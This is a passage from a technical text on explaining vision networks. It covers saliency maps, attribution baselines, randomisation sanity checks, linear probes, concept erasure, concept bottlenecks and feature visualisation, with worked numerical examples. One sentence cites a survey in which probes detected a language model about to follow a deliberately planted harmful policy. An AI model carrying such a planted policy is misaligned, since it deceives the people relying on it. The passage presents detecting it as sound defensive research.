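Stretching the grid has the same fault that Carmichael and colleagues found in ProtoPNet's highlighted regions, because a cell can depend on much more of the picture than the square beneath it. The fault is worse in vision transformers. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) follow the common practice of taking the patch representations after the last transformer layer and arranging them in a grid. By then, attention has mixed information from every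 patch into every other, so the evidence behind a hot cell over the kerb may have come from elsewhere in the image.

### Shares of the score and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients divides up the score by comparing the picture with a baseline b, a second picture that stands for the absence of whatever is in the first. The computer blends gradually from b to x, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies by the total change in each pixel:

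IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The shares of all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness.

For f at x = 2 with baseline 0, the blend runs from brightness 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 1/2, and the patch's share is 2 × 1/2 = 1. With baseline 1, the slope is 0 throughout, so the share is (2 − 1) × 0 = 0. For the same model and picture, the patch therefore receives either the whole score or none of it, depending on the baseline.

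Neither answer is wrong. Baseline 0 compares the patch with black, and baseline 1 compares it with mid-grey. If the patch is a white stripe on a zebra crossing, the engineer has to decide whether its absence means darkness or bare grey asphalt. The task doesn't settle this, because even a complete specification of "pedestrian" would only fix the right answer for each image. It would not determine what the camera should have recorded if a given pedestrian had not been there.

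The usual baseline is a black picture. If the image shows a woman in a black coat, the coat's pixels equal those of the baseline, so xᵢ − bᵢ is zero and their share is zero, however heavily the network relies on them. A white baseline would give the black coat a share but cause the same problem for a white coat. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) compared two baselines in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* and found that one generally did better, but they see no way to know the right one in advance without strong extra knowledge of the data and the model.

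Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a picture, the method starts from a baseline, adds the parts one at a time and records how much each raises the score. A part's share is its average rise over all possible orders. For the head-or-legs classifier, whichever part comes first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. If the classifier required both a head and legs, whichever part came second would raise the score from 0 to 1, and each would again get 1/2.

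The Shapley values are therefore the same under both rules, even though covering the legs changes nothing under "or" and takes the score to 0 under "and". An engineer can't use them to find out whether the car will notice someone whose legs are behind a parked van.

With 196 patches there are too many orders to try, so software approximates the Shapley values. SHAP, the best-known method, typically fills in the missing parts from training examples, which is another choice about what it means for a part to be absent. GradientSHAP, a faster related method for neural networks, averages gradients over noisy blends of the picture with randomly chosen baselines.

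### What a share can't show

The head-and-legs example is a small case of a general result. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for many kinds of model, someone who sees only the output of methods such as integrated gradients or SHAP may do no better than random guessing when inferring how the model behaves on inputs near the picture. Three one-input models, each with a score of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, show how this happens.

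| Score | Share of x at 2, from baseline 0 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | No change |
| x/2 | 1 | Score rises |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 1 | Score falls |

The shares are equal because completeness requires a single input to receive the whole difference from the baseline. How the model gets from 0 to 1 does not affect the share, but it determines how the model behaves near x = 2.

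The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, which requires that when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both. The theorem also assumes that the input in question can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black picture usually does. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the picture with straight-line behaviour farther away, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.

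Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the picture and any share the map could assign, some model in the class has both. A user might want to know whether a watermark affects the score. In the worst case, the rate at which the user catches harmful watermarks and the rate at which they clear harmless ones add up to at most 100%. A user who ignores the map and says "harmful" at random 30% of the time does just as well, catching 30% of the harmful watermarks and clearing 70% of the harmless ones.

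The theorem concerns the worst case. It rules out a guarantee, but training might never produce the awkward models that the proof constructs. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for a very simple family of models, with one input and a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the share is wrong at least a quarter of the time for some ordinary baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, three of them collections of small images, and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a given input, such as a pixel, would raise the score, and if the score was unusually sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the picture, were also close to chance on images.

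The image experiments are less damaging to saliency maps than they seem, because they tested only single pixels. People rarely use a saliency map to learn about one pixel, and a single pixel has little effect on most classifiers. The proof also covers groups of inputs, but the experiments don't show how often a map is misleading about a region the size of a leg.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient when changes are small enough. The gradient then always shows whether the score is sensitive to the change, while a method with a distant baseline can still fail. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered pictures to test whether the score is sensitive. They calculate that for ten pixels where a watermark appears, roughly 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the models whose score moves by more than 1% when those pixels change by 5%,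 with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how fast the score can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the approach suits an engineer who already suspects a particular marker but is useless for searching a whole photograph.

### Maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more modest test. A map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses that learning. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and compared the maps before and after. The networks included a convolutional network trained on ImageNet (Inception v3) and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

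Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when no trained weights remained, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by one from guided backpropagation. An engineer could see a crisp outline of a bird in one of these maps and learn nothing about the network, because an edge detector, which involves no training, draws a very similar outline.

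The result for integrated gradients depends on how one compares the maps. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible, and the maps still scored as similar when signs were ignored. With signs included, the correlation between the maps' pixel rankings fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird stays visible because the formula multiplies the averaged gradient by x − b, so the picture shows through whatever the gradient is. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients dropped to near zero once the last layer was random.

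In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on a training set of digit images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Because the labels were random, the network did no better than chance on new digits. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and the maps from integrated gradients kept the digit's shape, so an analyst could have mistaken either for a sensible explanation.

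The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) concludes that a map insensitive to the weights can't help anyone debug the model. Few people dispute that, but critics question whether the test detects insensitivity.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task distorted the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map should highlight it, and a random network may well respond to it too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were sensitive to the weights. To avoid this problem, they designed tasks such as one that joined a picture from one group of classes, such as an espresso, to a picture from another, such as a baboon, and trained a network to name only the member of the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained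 network but both halves for a random one. Their evidence consists of example maps, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. On ordinary photographs, however, a user still couldn't tell a trained network's map from a random network's. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a useless map can get an excellent score. Maps score well if they have little similarity before and after randomization, and two maps of independent random noise have almost none. Gradients in ReLU networks behave rather like noise, which may be part of the reason they pass the test.

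Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same when later layers are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whether the later layers have trained or random weights, so a good map should leave it blank in both cases. In ResNet-34, connections that skip over layers carry much of the signal past a randomised layer, and the class scores before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change when only the top layers are random, but it is a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed similar even when every layer was randomised.

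The test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of vision transformer, found little similarity between the maps before and after, and concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test doesn't support that conclusion, because noise would also have passed. Passing rules out only one way a map can be wrong, though failing is informative, at least on a suitable task.

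### When methods disagree

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backward through the network, did badly on the test that randomizes the network's weights. But both methods did well on a second test, in which the researchers covered each map's highest-ranked regions with patches from a blurred copy of the image. There they predicted the fall in the score much better than the gradient or integrated gradients did. A team that used only one of these tests would therefore reject a method that does well on the other.

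Some disagreements between maps are harmless. Occlusion and Shapley values differ on the head-or-legs classifier because they measure different things, and both are correct. The engineer only has to know which measurement is needed. Other disagreements are harder to settle. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a published example in which SHAP and integrated gradients, both meant to divide the score fairly, divided it differently, and nobody could say which was right.

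*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the underlying problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit a network equally well. It cites experiments in which researchers altered a picture so that the map changed almost arbitrarily while the network's output stayed the same. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared, under a standard analysis, to respond to photographs of people. The paper recommends running every interpretability method on randomised networks too, and reporting only results that clearly exceed those from the randomised networks. This turns Adebayo and colleagues' pass-or-fail check into a measurement, though the paper admits that the test is a low bar.

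Retraining is another source of disagreement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when features are correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models and put all the features in order. If one network relies mostly on the camel's shape and an equally accurate one mostly on the sand, a faithful ranking has to change between them. The preprint's worked examples are ensembles of decision trees and a form of linear regression, but neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated.

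This instability is not a defect for an engineer examining one network, because the map should change when the network's cues do. It is a problem when someone uses the map to learn about the world. If a research group trains one network on retinal photographs and publishes a map of "the regions that reveal a patient's sex", the map may show cues that the network learned only because of its random seed.

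### Scoring maps by overlap with the object

People often choose between saliency maps by comparing them with a hand-drawn outline of the object. Cedro and Chlebus used this comparison to test whether bigger networks give better explanations. They studied 11 ResNet, DenseNet and vision transformer models, which had between 7 million and 303 million weights. The images were chest X-rays of people with and without COVID-19, photographs of cats and dogs, and X-rays for detecting pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung. For each model they made maps with the gradient, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and a method that swaps patches between images.

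The simplest score is the fraction of the map's K highest-ranked pixels that fall inside an outline containing K pixels. This score and a second one that also takes signs into account gave 90 comparisons between models of different sizes. The largest model in a family scored best in 11. In 31, the sizes differed significantly but a smaller model matched or beat the largest, and in 48 there was no significant difference. Most of the differences were small.

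The study counts against assuming that a bigger network will be easier to explain, but the scores were so low that it is hard to conclude much more. A map that ranked pixels at random would score, on average, the fraction of the picture inside the outline. That is about 0.30 for the pets, where the real maps scored 0.29 to 0.46, and 0.18 for the COVID-19 X-rays, where they scored 0.20 to 0.38. If most maps are only a little better than random, a network that is easier to explain will be hard to distinguish from the others. The largest model tested was also small by current standards, with less than a twentieth of the weights of the largest DINOv3.

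The ranking of the methods also changed between datasets. For a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, Grad-CAM had the highest overlap of the five on pets (0.36) and the lowest on the COVID-19 X-rays (0.22), where swapping patches scored 0.35. High overlap also did not go together with dependence on the weights. When Cedro and Chlebus randomised ten layers of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, its maps changed almost completely, far more than those from a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. Yet pretraining did not reliably improve the two scores. In 60 comparisons, pretrained models scored significantly higher in 15, models trained from scratch matched or beat them in 15, and 30 showed no significant difference.

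The pneumothorax results look the most alarming, because several models separated sick from healthy patients fairly well, with an AUC of up to 0.87, but the overlap was never above 0.033. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may have relied on cues outside the annotated region. But the annotated regions cover only 1.4% of the image on average, so a random map would score about 0.014, and a small error in position could make a map miss the region entirely. The low scores are equally consistent with a network that relies on the wrong part of the image and with a map that fails to show which part a good network uses.

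Overlap can't distinguish these possibilities because the outline serves as the right answer for both the network and the map. For the network that recognises camels by the sand, a faithful map would highlight the sand and score close to zero, while a tool that ignored the network and outlined the animal would score close to one. Choosing explanation methods by overlap would therefore favour the tool that hides the shortcut.

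It also isn't obvious that a network should use only the object. If the label were "desert" instead of "camel", the outline would have to go around everything except the animal. Even for "pedestrian", the kerb, a shadow or a bicycle can help a careful person recognise a distant figure at dusk, and doctors use signs outside the diseased area, as Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge. Drawing an outline partly specifies which evidence counts. It may be sensible to require a network to use only the evidence inside the outline, but the label alone doesn't imply that requirement.

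Overlap is a fair test of a saliency map when the task's designer has ensured that only one part of the image can determine the label, as in Yona and Greenfeld's pairs. On ordinary photographs, a high overlap score could mean that the network uses the object and the map shows this, or that the map would highlight the object whether or not the network used it.

### Where, but not what

Even if all these problems were solved, and a map correctly showed that the woman's legs raised the pedestrian score, the engineer would know where the evidence was but not what it was. The network might have responded to a pair of vertical edges, the texture of denim, the contrast with the road or the shape of a knee. Each of these would highlight much the same area on the map, but they would lead the engineer to expect different scores for a person in a long skirt or a pair of bollards.

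The ambiguity is worst when the map highlights the expected region. A hot spot on a hospital's marker is suspicious whatever the network saw in it, and DeGrave and colleagues could follow it up by swapping markers. A hot spot on the lungs looks reassuring, but the network may be responding to sharpness or contrast there, which differ between hospitals. Properties of the whole image, such as the compression artefacts in Hoffmann and colleagues' bird images, have no specific location, so no overlay can point to them.

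In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) try to name what each highlighted region shows, such as "yellow beak". Their system collects candidate attributes for a class, uses a separate segmentation model to find them in the images, and measures how strongly the classifier's internal activations match each one. It then produces a map for each attribute, though so far only for convolutional networks. Elisha and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several tests of faithfulness and concept quality.

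The names add information only if the network responds to beaks themselves, rather than to something that tends to accompany them. ConEx also has to choose how to represent a missing part. To measure how much "yellow beak" contributed, it sets the pixels in that region to zero and calculates the relative drop in the score. If zero stands for black, doing this to a bird with a black beak would change very few pixels, and the beak would get almost no weight even if the network relied on it heavily.

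## Probes and named concepts

The engineer can't tell from a heatmap over the woman's bicycle whether the network has recognised a bicycle there. To look for the concept in the network's representation, she can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict "bicycle" or "no bicycle" from the activations of one layer.

### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the simplest version. If hₖ is the list of activations at layer k, the probe computes

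softmax(W hₖ + b)

where W and b are the probe's own weights. For a yes-or-no property and a layer of 768 activations, a single weighted sum is enough, so the probe has only 769 numbers to learn.

The engineer freezes the network's weights, runs labelled pictures through it and stores the activations. She then trains W and b as she would a new classification head and measures the probe's accuracy on held-out pictures. The labels can describe any property, including one not used to train the network. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system.

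One test trained probes on ResNet-50, using ImageNet's own classes as the labels. A probe on a reduced version of the raw pixels got 99% of the pictures wrong. The error fell to 88% after the third block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last.

A probe's higher accuracy on later layers can't come from new information about the picture, because each layer receives only the previous layer's output. The later layers put the information into a form that a weighted sum can extract. Probe accuracy therefore measures how accessible a property is, and a low score doesn't show that the property is absent.

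### Decoded, computed or used

People cite high probe accuracy in support of three different claims:

- The property can be decoded, meaning that a simple function recovers it from the layer.
- The network computes the property, meaning that its own layers work it out instead of leaving that to the probe.
- The network uses the property, meaning that its output would change if the layer represented the property differently.

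Suppose a probe on a middle layer of the pedestrian classifier detects wheelchairs with 95% accuracy. This shows that wheelchairs can be decoded from that layer, at least in pictures like the ones used to test the probe. But the layer may represent only large dark circles near the ground, and the probe may have learned that such circles are usually wheelchair wheels, in which case the network itself doesn't compute whether a wheelchair is present.

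Even if the network represents a concept, the pedestrian head may not use it. This is a real possibility with a frozen base such as DINOv3, which represents many things unrelated to pedestrians. The head could then miss a wheelchair user whom the probe detects easily.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, treats probes as evidence that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Sometimes it is enough to know that the information is present. The survey describes simple linear probes that detected, with an AUC above 99%, when a language model was about to follow a deliberately planted harmful policy. An engineer could likewise run the wheelchair probe as an alarm beside the classifier, whether or not the classifier uses that information.

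### Control tasks

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from a representation that preserves its input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to see how much of the accuracy might come from the probe itself. They worked with language, where a common probing task is to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

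Suppose one probe scores 95% on "wheelchair" and 90% on arbitrary labels, while another scores 85% and 60%. Their selectivities, the differences between the two scores, are 5 and 25 points. The first probe's 95% is weaker evidence about the network, because a probe that learns arbitrary labels almost as well might have scored highly whatever the layer represented. A similar control for street pictures needs something that recurs across pictures, as words recur across sentences. The engineer could give each street a random label and test the probe on new pictures of the same streets.

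In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was 0.1 points better on the real task but much better at memorising. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second were 5.4 points more selective.

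Other researchers dispute how much selectivity can show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task a poor match for real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it the worst probe in the study, but the study's other evidence contradicted that ranking. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the control task with a measure that counts both accuracy and the effort of extracting the labels. Selectivity is probably best read as a warning about over-flexible probes, and none of these measures shows whether the network uses the property.

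### Erasing a property

To test for use, an engineer can remove the property from the representation and see whether the output changes. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property has a direction, given by its list of weights w. If ŵ is w rescaled to length one, the edited representation is

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

For example, if ŵ = (1, 0), the representation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The engineer then runs the remaining layers on h′. If pedestrian scores for wheelchair users fall much further than when she removes a random direction, the network probably uses something along w.

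Erasing one direction may not fully remove a property, because a second probe can sometimes recover it from what is left. Some methods therefore repeatedly fit a probe and erase the direction it finds. Barez and colleagues caution that the network may still use the property through a redundant copy or another route even if the output doesn't change, and that a changed output may reflect something else the erasure removed. For example, wheelchair wheels and bicycle wheels could easily share a direction, so erasing one could also erase the other.

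Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed a vision transformer that had learned only to classify images. Sanghavi trained the probes on 675 indoor scenes to predict each patch's distance from the camera. At layer 8, a linear probe was off by 0.88 metres on average, compared with 1.12 metres for the same layer of a network with random weights, so training had made depth easier to read. Sanghavi also concludes that depth becomes readable two or three layers later than object boundaries, but this is doubtful because the depth error was as low at layer 5 as at layer 8.

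Sanghavi then erased the probe's direction at layer 8 and applied the same probe again. Its error rose to 1.60 metres, while removing random directions had almost no effect. After the erasure, the weighted sum w · h′ is always zero, so the probe gives the same answer, b, for every patch. This would happen even if the network never used depth. Sanghavi acknowledges that the experiment shows only that the probe needs the direction, and that testing the network would require examining its class scores.

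### Which patches belong together

A pedestrian in our picture covers many patches, and nothing in a vision transformer's design says which patches belong to the same person. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether pretrained networks represent this anyway. Their probe takes the representations x and y of two patches and estimates the probability that they belong to one object:

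σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

Here σ maps any number to a number between 0 and 1. The multiplication matters because a linear probe could only add a score for x to a score for y, and that sum can't show whether the two match.

The probes were trained on photographs in which people had outlined every object. Always answering "different" for a pair of patches would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe's accuracy was 90.2% on DINOv2-Large, 84.2% on a transformer trained with ImageNet labels, 82.9% on CLIP, and 76.3% on MAE, a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The probe had the same form each time, so it alone can't explain these differences. The differences suggest that some kinds of training lead a network to compute which patches belong to the same object.

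To test whether DINOv2 uses the information the probe reads, Li and colleagues shuffled that part of its representation among the patches of each image. They then retrained a small head to outline individual objects, and the overlap between its outlines and the correct ones fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. DINOv2's training loss also rose, from 0.618 to 0.675. Some of this damage could come just from disturbing the representation, and the researchers say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

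"Same object" may also be the wrong name for what the probe detects. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal fades with distance. In DINOv3, the average probability of "same object" for two patches within a large object was 0.74 when they were less than three patches apart and 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. A similar probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on the smallest objects but only 61.6% on the largest.

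The probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. A plain similarity comparison of the patches' representations showed only about half that gap. The signal Li and colleagues decoded therefore seems to reflect partly nearness and partly class. It is least reliable in cases like two pedestrians walking arm in arm, whom an engineer who took the name literally might expect the network to tell apart.

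### Depth and viewing direction

*Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (El Banani, Raj and colleagues, 2024) reported several limits on how well frozen networks represent three-dimensional structure. Later models do better on at least one of its tests, which compares the representations of the same physical point in two views of an object. Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3 matched 64.4% of such points, 4.3 percentage points more than DINOv2. The test compares representations directly, without a trained probe, so the score does not reflect anything a probe learned.

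A study that trains a probe can check whether its conclusions depend on the probe's size. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) compared four models on three measures of 3D structure. A smaller probe gave worse results throughout. The depth error rose from 0.323 to 0.374 for WAN2.1, a video generator, and from 0.534 to 0.623 for DINOv2. But the ranking of the four models did not change on any of the three measures, so it is more trustworthy than any single score.

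Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, designed a harder test of whether eight frozen models represent the direction from which a camera views two spheres. In ordinary pictures the spheres would shift as the camera moved, so a probe could predict the direction from their positions. Ding therefore rendered scenes in which the centres of both spheres stay at the same pixels from every viewpoint.

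On new scenes with familiar camera paths, the linear probes were off by 2 to 7 degrees on average, where guessing would give 90. This accuracy was not conclusive, because a small network that received only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows did about as well, with an error of 3.6 degrees. When Ding moved the camera outside the range used to fit the probes and the small network, the network's error rose to 63 degrees, while the probes on seven of the eight models stayed between 6 and 8 degrees. The models must have supplied information beyond those few measurements. The result was less consistent for scanned household objects, where some models' probes failed completely outside the familiar range.

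Ding also tested whether PixArt-α, one of the eight models, uses viewpoint information when it generates images from text. Two directions in its sixth block carried most of this information. Replacing the values along them with their averages raised the error of a probe on the next block from 7 to 37 degrees. Doing the same to six other directions, which together varied at least as much, raised it only to 9 degrees. Unlike Sanghavi's probe, this one reads a later layer, so averaging out the two directions does not guarantee that it will fail. The model's later layers therefore depend on those directions for information about the viewpoint.

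Yet when Ding rewrote the same directions during image generation to turn the view by 90 or 180 degrees, the view moved by at most 7 degrees. The edits instead changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor's texture. This part of the study covers only eight scenes, but it shows that a property can be easy to decode, and important to later layers, without controlling the aspect of the output it is named after.

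### Methods that start from a list of concepts

A probe tests for one named property at a time, whereas Network Dissection tests each unit in a network against a list of concepts. Colin and colleagues believe it was the first framework for comparing the interpretability of different vision models. It uses images in which people have outlined many concepts pixel by pixel. For each unit, it marks the regions where the unit is most active and compares them with every concept's outlines. The score for a concept is the area the two share divided by the total area that either covers. If a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 800 and the two share 400, the score for "wheel" is 400/1,400, or about 0.29. The method names the unit after its highest-scoring concept if that score passes a threshold.

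The method involves no training, so it can't memorise labels as a flexible probe can. But Colin and colleagues point out that it covers only single units and the concepts in its collection. A unit that responds to the shadow under a parked car may get no name, or may be named "wheel" because wheels are usually nearby.

With concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, users can define a concept by choosing examples. The user collects pictures that show wheelchairs and random pictures that don't, then trains a linear probe to separate their activations at one layer. The vector v is the direction that points from the random pictures towards the wheelchairs. For any picture of a pedestrian, the method then computes

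sensitivity = ∇S(h) · v

where ∇S(h) is the gradient of the pedestrian score with respect to that layer's activations. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "wheelchair" would raise the score. The usual summary is the share of a class's pictures with positive sensitivity, which users compare with the shares they get from vectors built on random pictures alone.

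The gradient links the concept to the output, which an ordinary probe doesn't do. But it has the same saturation problem as saliency maps, because a concept can matter a lot even when changing it slightly has no effect on the output. The vector v also represents whatever distinguishes the two sets of pictures, so if most of the wheelchair pictures come from hospitals, it may partly represent pale corridors.

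Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, have one part that scores the named concepts and a second that computes the final label from those scores. Training requires a label for every concept in every picture, which is expensive, but a user can then correct a wrong score. If a blanket hides someone's legs and the score for "two legs" is 0.1, the user can set it to 1 and see what the model would have answered.

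A probe does not establish whether the network uses the property it detects. A concept bottleneck model has to use its concept scores to make a prediction, as ProtoPNet does with its similarity scores. However, the score for "two legs" may also represent something other than legs.

### Concept leakage

Concept scores often carry information beyond the named concept that helps predict the label, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the score for "two legs" is 0.93 when a person stands on plain asphalt and 0.97 when the same person stands on a zebra crossing. A reader would take both as a clear yes. But if the second part of the model computes 100 × (score − 0.95), the results are −2 and 2, which correspond to pedestrian scores of about 0.12 and 0.88. The crossing's white stripes have changed the prediction, but the displayed explanation includes only legs.

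Leakage is most likely when engineers train both parts together, because the loss for the label then adjusts the concept scores too. Training the concept part first and freezing it prevents this, but its confidence may still vary with the background. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes small differences, though the remaining errors can still follow a pattern. Rounding also tends to reduce accuracy when the concept list omits something the label depends on.

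Engineers can test for leakage by replacing the predicted concept scores with the true values. If the scores represented only their concepts, this should usually improve accuracy. If accuracy falls, the second part was probably relying on other information in the scores. A probe can then test for a specific kind of information, for example by trying to detect zebra crossings from the concept scores, using only people whose legs are visible.

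Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure how much excess information concept scores carry about the label, beyond what the true concepts would reveal, and about each other. They report that these measures predict how a model behaves when users correct its concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that training a score to predict a concept does not prevent the score from carrying other information. It adds a penalty that discourages each part of the bottleneck from retaining information beyond its own concept. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of what a score means by tying each concept to visual examples that a person can check.

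These repairs are useful, but they can't complete the list of concepts. If "upright shape", "two legs" and "head" are not enough to recognise pedestrians, a model without leakage will be less accurate than one with it. Engineers then have to accept the lower accuracy or find the missing concept.

### Cues that nobody named

A list of concepts partially specifies the evidence that a network should or shouldn't use. It works well for cues that somebody already suspects. A hospital worried about the metal markers on X-rays can train a probe to identify the source hospital, erase the probe's direction and see whether the pneumonia scores change. But the list can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought to include, such as shoulder position in the COVID-19 X-rays.

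Comparing accuracies can at least show that a list of named concepts is incomplete. Suppose the pedestrian classifier is right 99% of the time on a test set, while the best possible predictor that receives only the true concept labels is right 91% of the time. The classifier must be using something outside the list, though the comparison doesn't identify what it is. A network can also use something outside the list without producing a gap. In the original photographs of cows and camels, the concept "camel shape" would leave no gap even for a network that uses only the sand.

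## Feature visualisation and features people can understand

Researchers do not need a list of concepts if they start from the network and find the images that activate a given unit most strongly. They either search a collection of photographs or compute a new image from scratch, a method called feature visualisation.

### Climbing the gradient of a unit

Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts a picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and repeat the step

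x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where x is the picture, a is the unit's activation and η sets the size of the step. Each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.

Take a unit with only two inputs, the brightnesses x₁ and x₂ of neighbouring pixels, and the activation

a = max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂)

When the unit is active, the gradient is (3, −2), so each step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, gradient ascent ends at (1, 0), where the activation is 3. The final image has a bright pixel next to a dark one, which correctly suggests that the unit responds to an edge.

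The same procedure works for a whole filter or for a class score. Olah and colleagues got better images of a class by maximising its score before softmax. Suppose the pedestrian classifier's scores before softmax are 2 for "pedestrian" and −1 for "no pedestrian". Lowering the second score to −4 raises the softmax probability of "pedestrian" from 0.95 to 0.998 without making the image look any more like a pedestrian.

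A computed image can separate what activates a unit from what usually accompanies it. If the photographs that most activate a unit all contain people on zebra crossings, they don't show whether the unit responds to the people or the stripes. A computed image that contains only stripes would suggest that it responds to the stripes.

### What the constraints add

Without further constraints, the procedure usually produces an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns. The unit responds strongly to this image, but a person can't recognise anything in it. The patterns seem closely related to the invisible changes that made a network classify Madry's pig as an airliner. Olah and colleagues don't fully understand why the patterns form, but part of the cause seems to be that some layers skip pixels as they shrink the image, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

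To get a legible image, researchers restrict the search, and each restriction affects what the image shows.

| Restriction | How it works | What it adds or hides |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on fine detail | Blurs the image or penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Adds smoothness and weakens real edges |
| Random movement | Shifts, turns and rescales the image slightly before each step | Hides sensitivity to exact position |
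| Learned image model | Searches only among images that a second network can generate | Adds realistic detail that may come from the second network |

Olah and colleagues optimised most of their images over 2,560 steps. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also adjusted the strengths of coarse and fine patterns instead of individual pixels, which made the images look much better. They couldn't tell whether this change only speeds up the search or also changes which image it finds.

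Researchers choose all of these settings, largely by whether the results look good. The finished image therefore partly reflects their idea of a natural picture, which has no specification either. With a learned image model, the visualisation of a unit that responds to any dark circle might show a convincing car wheel, with tyre and hubcap details that don't affect the unit's response. That image would look more plausible than a noisy circle but would show less accurately what the unit responds to.

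A single image can also show too little of what a unit responds to. One image by Olah and colleagues seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then optimised several images together, favouring differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. But favouring differences can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, so it is risky to interpret the images without the photographs.

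### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

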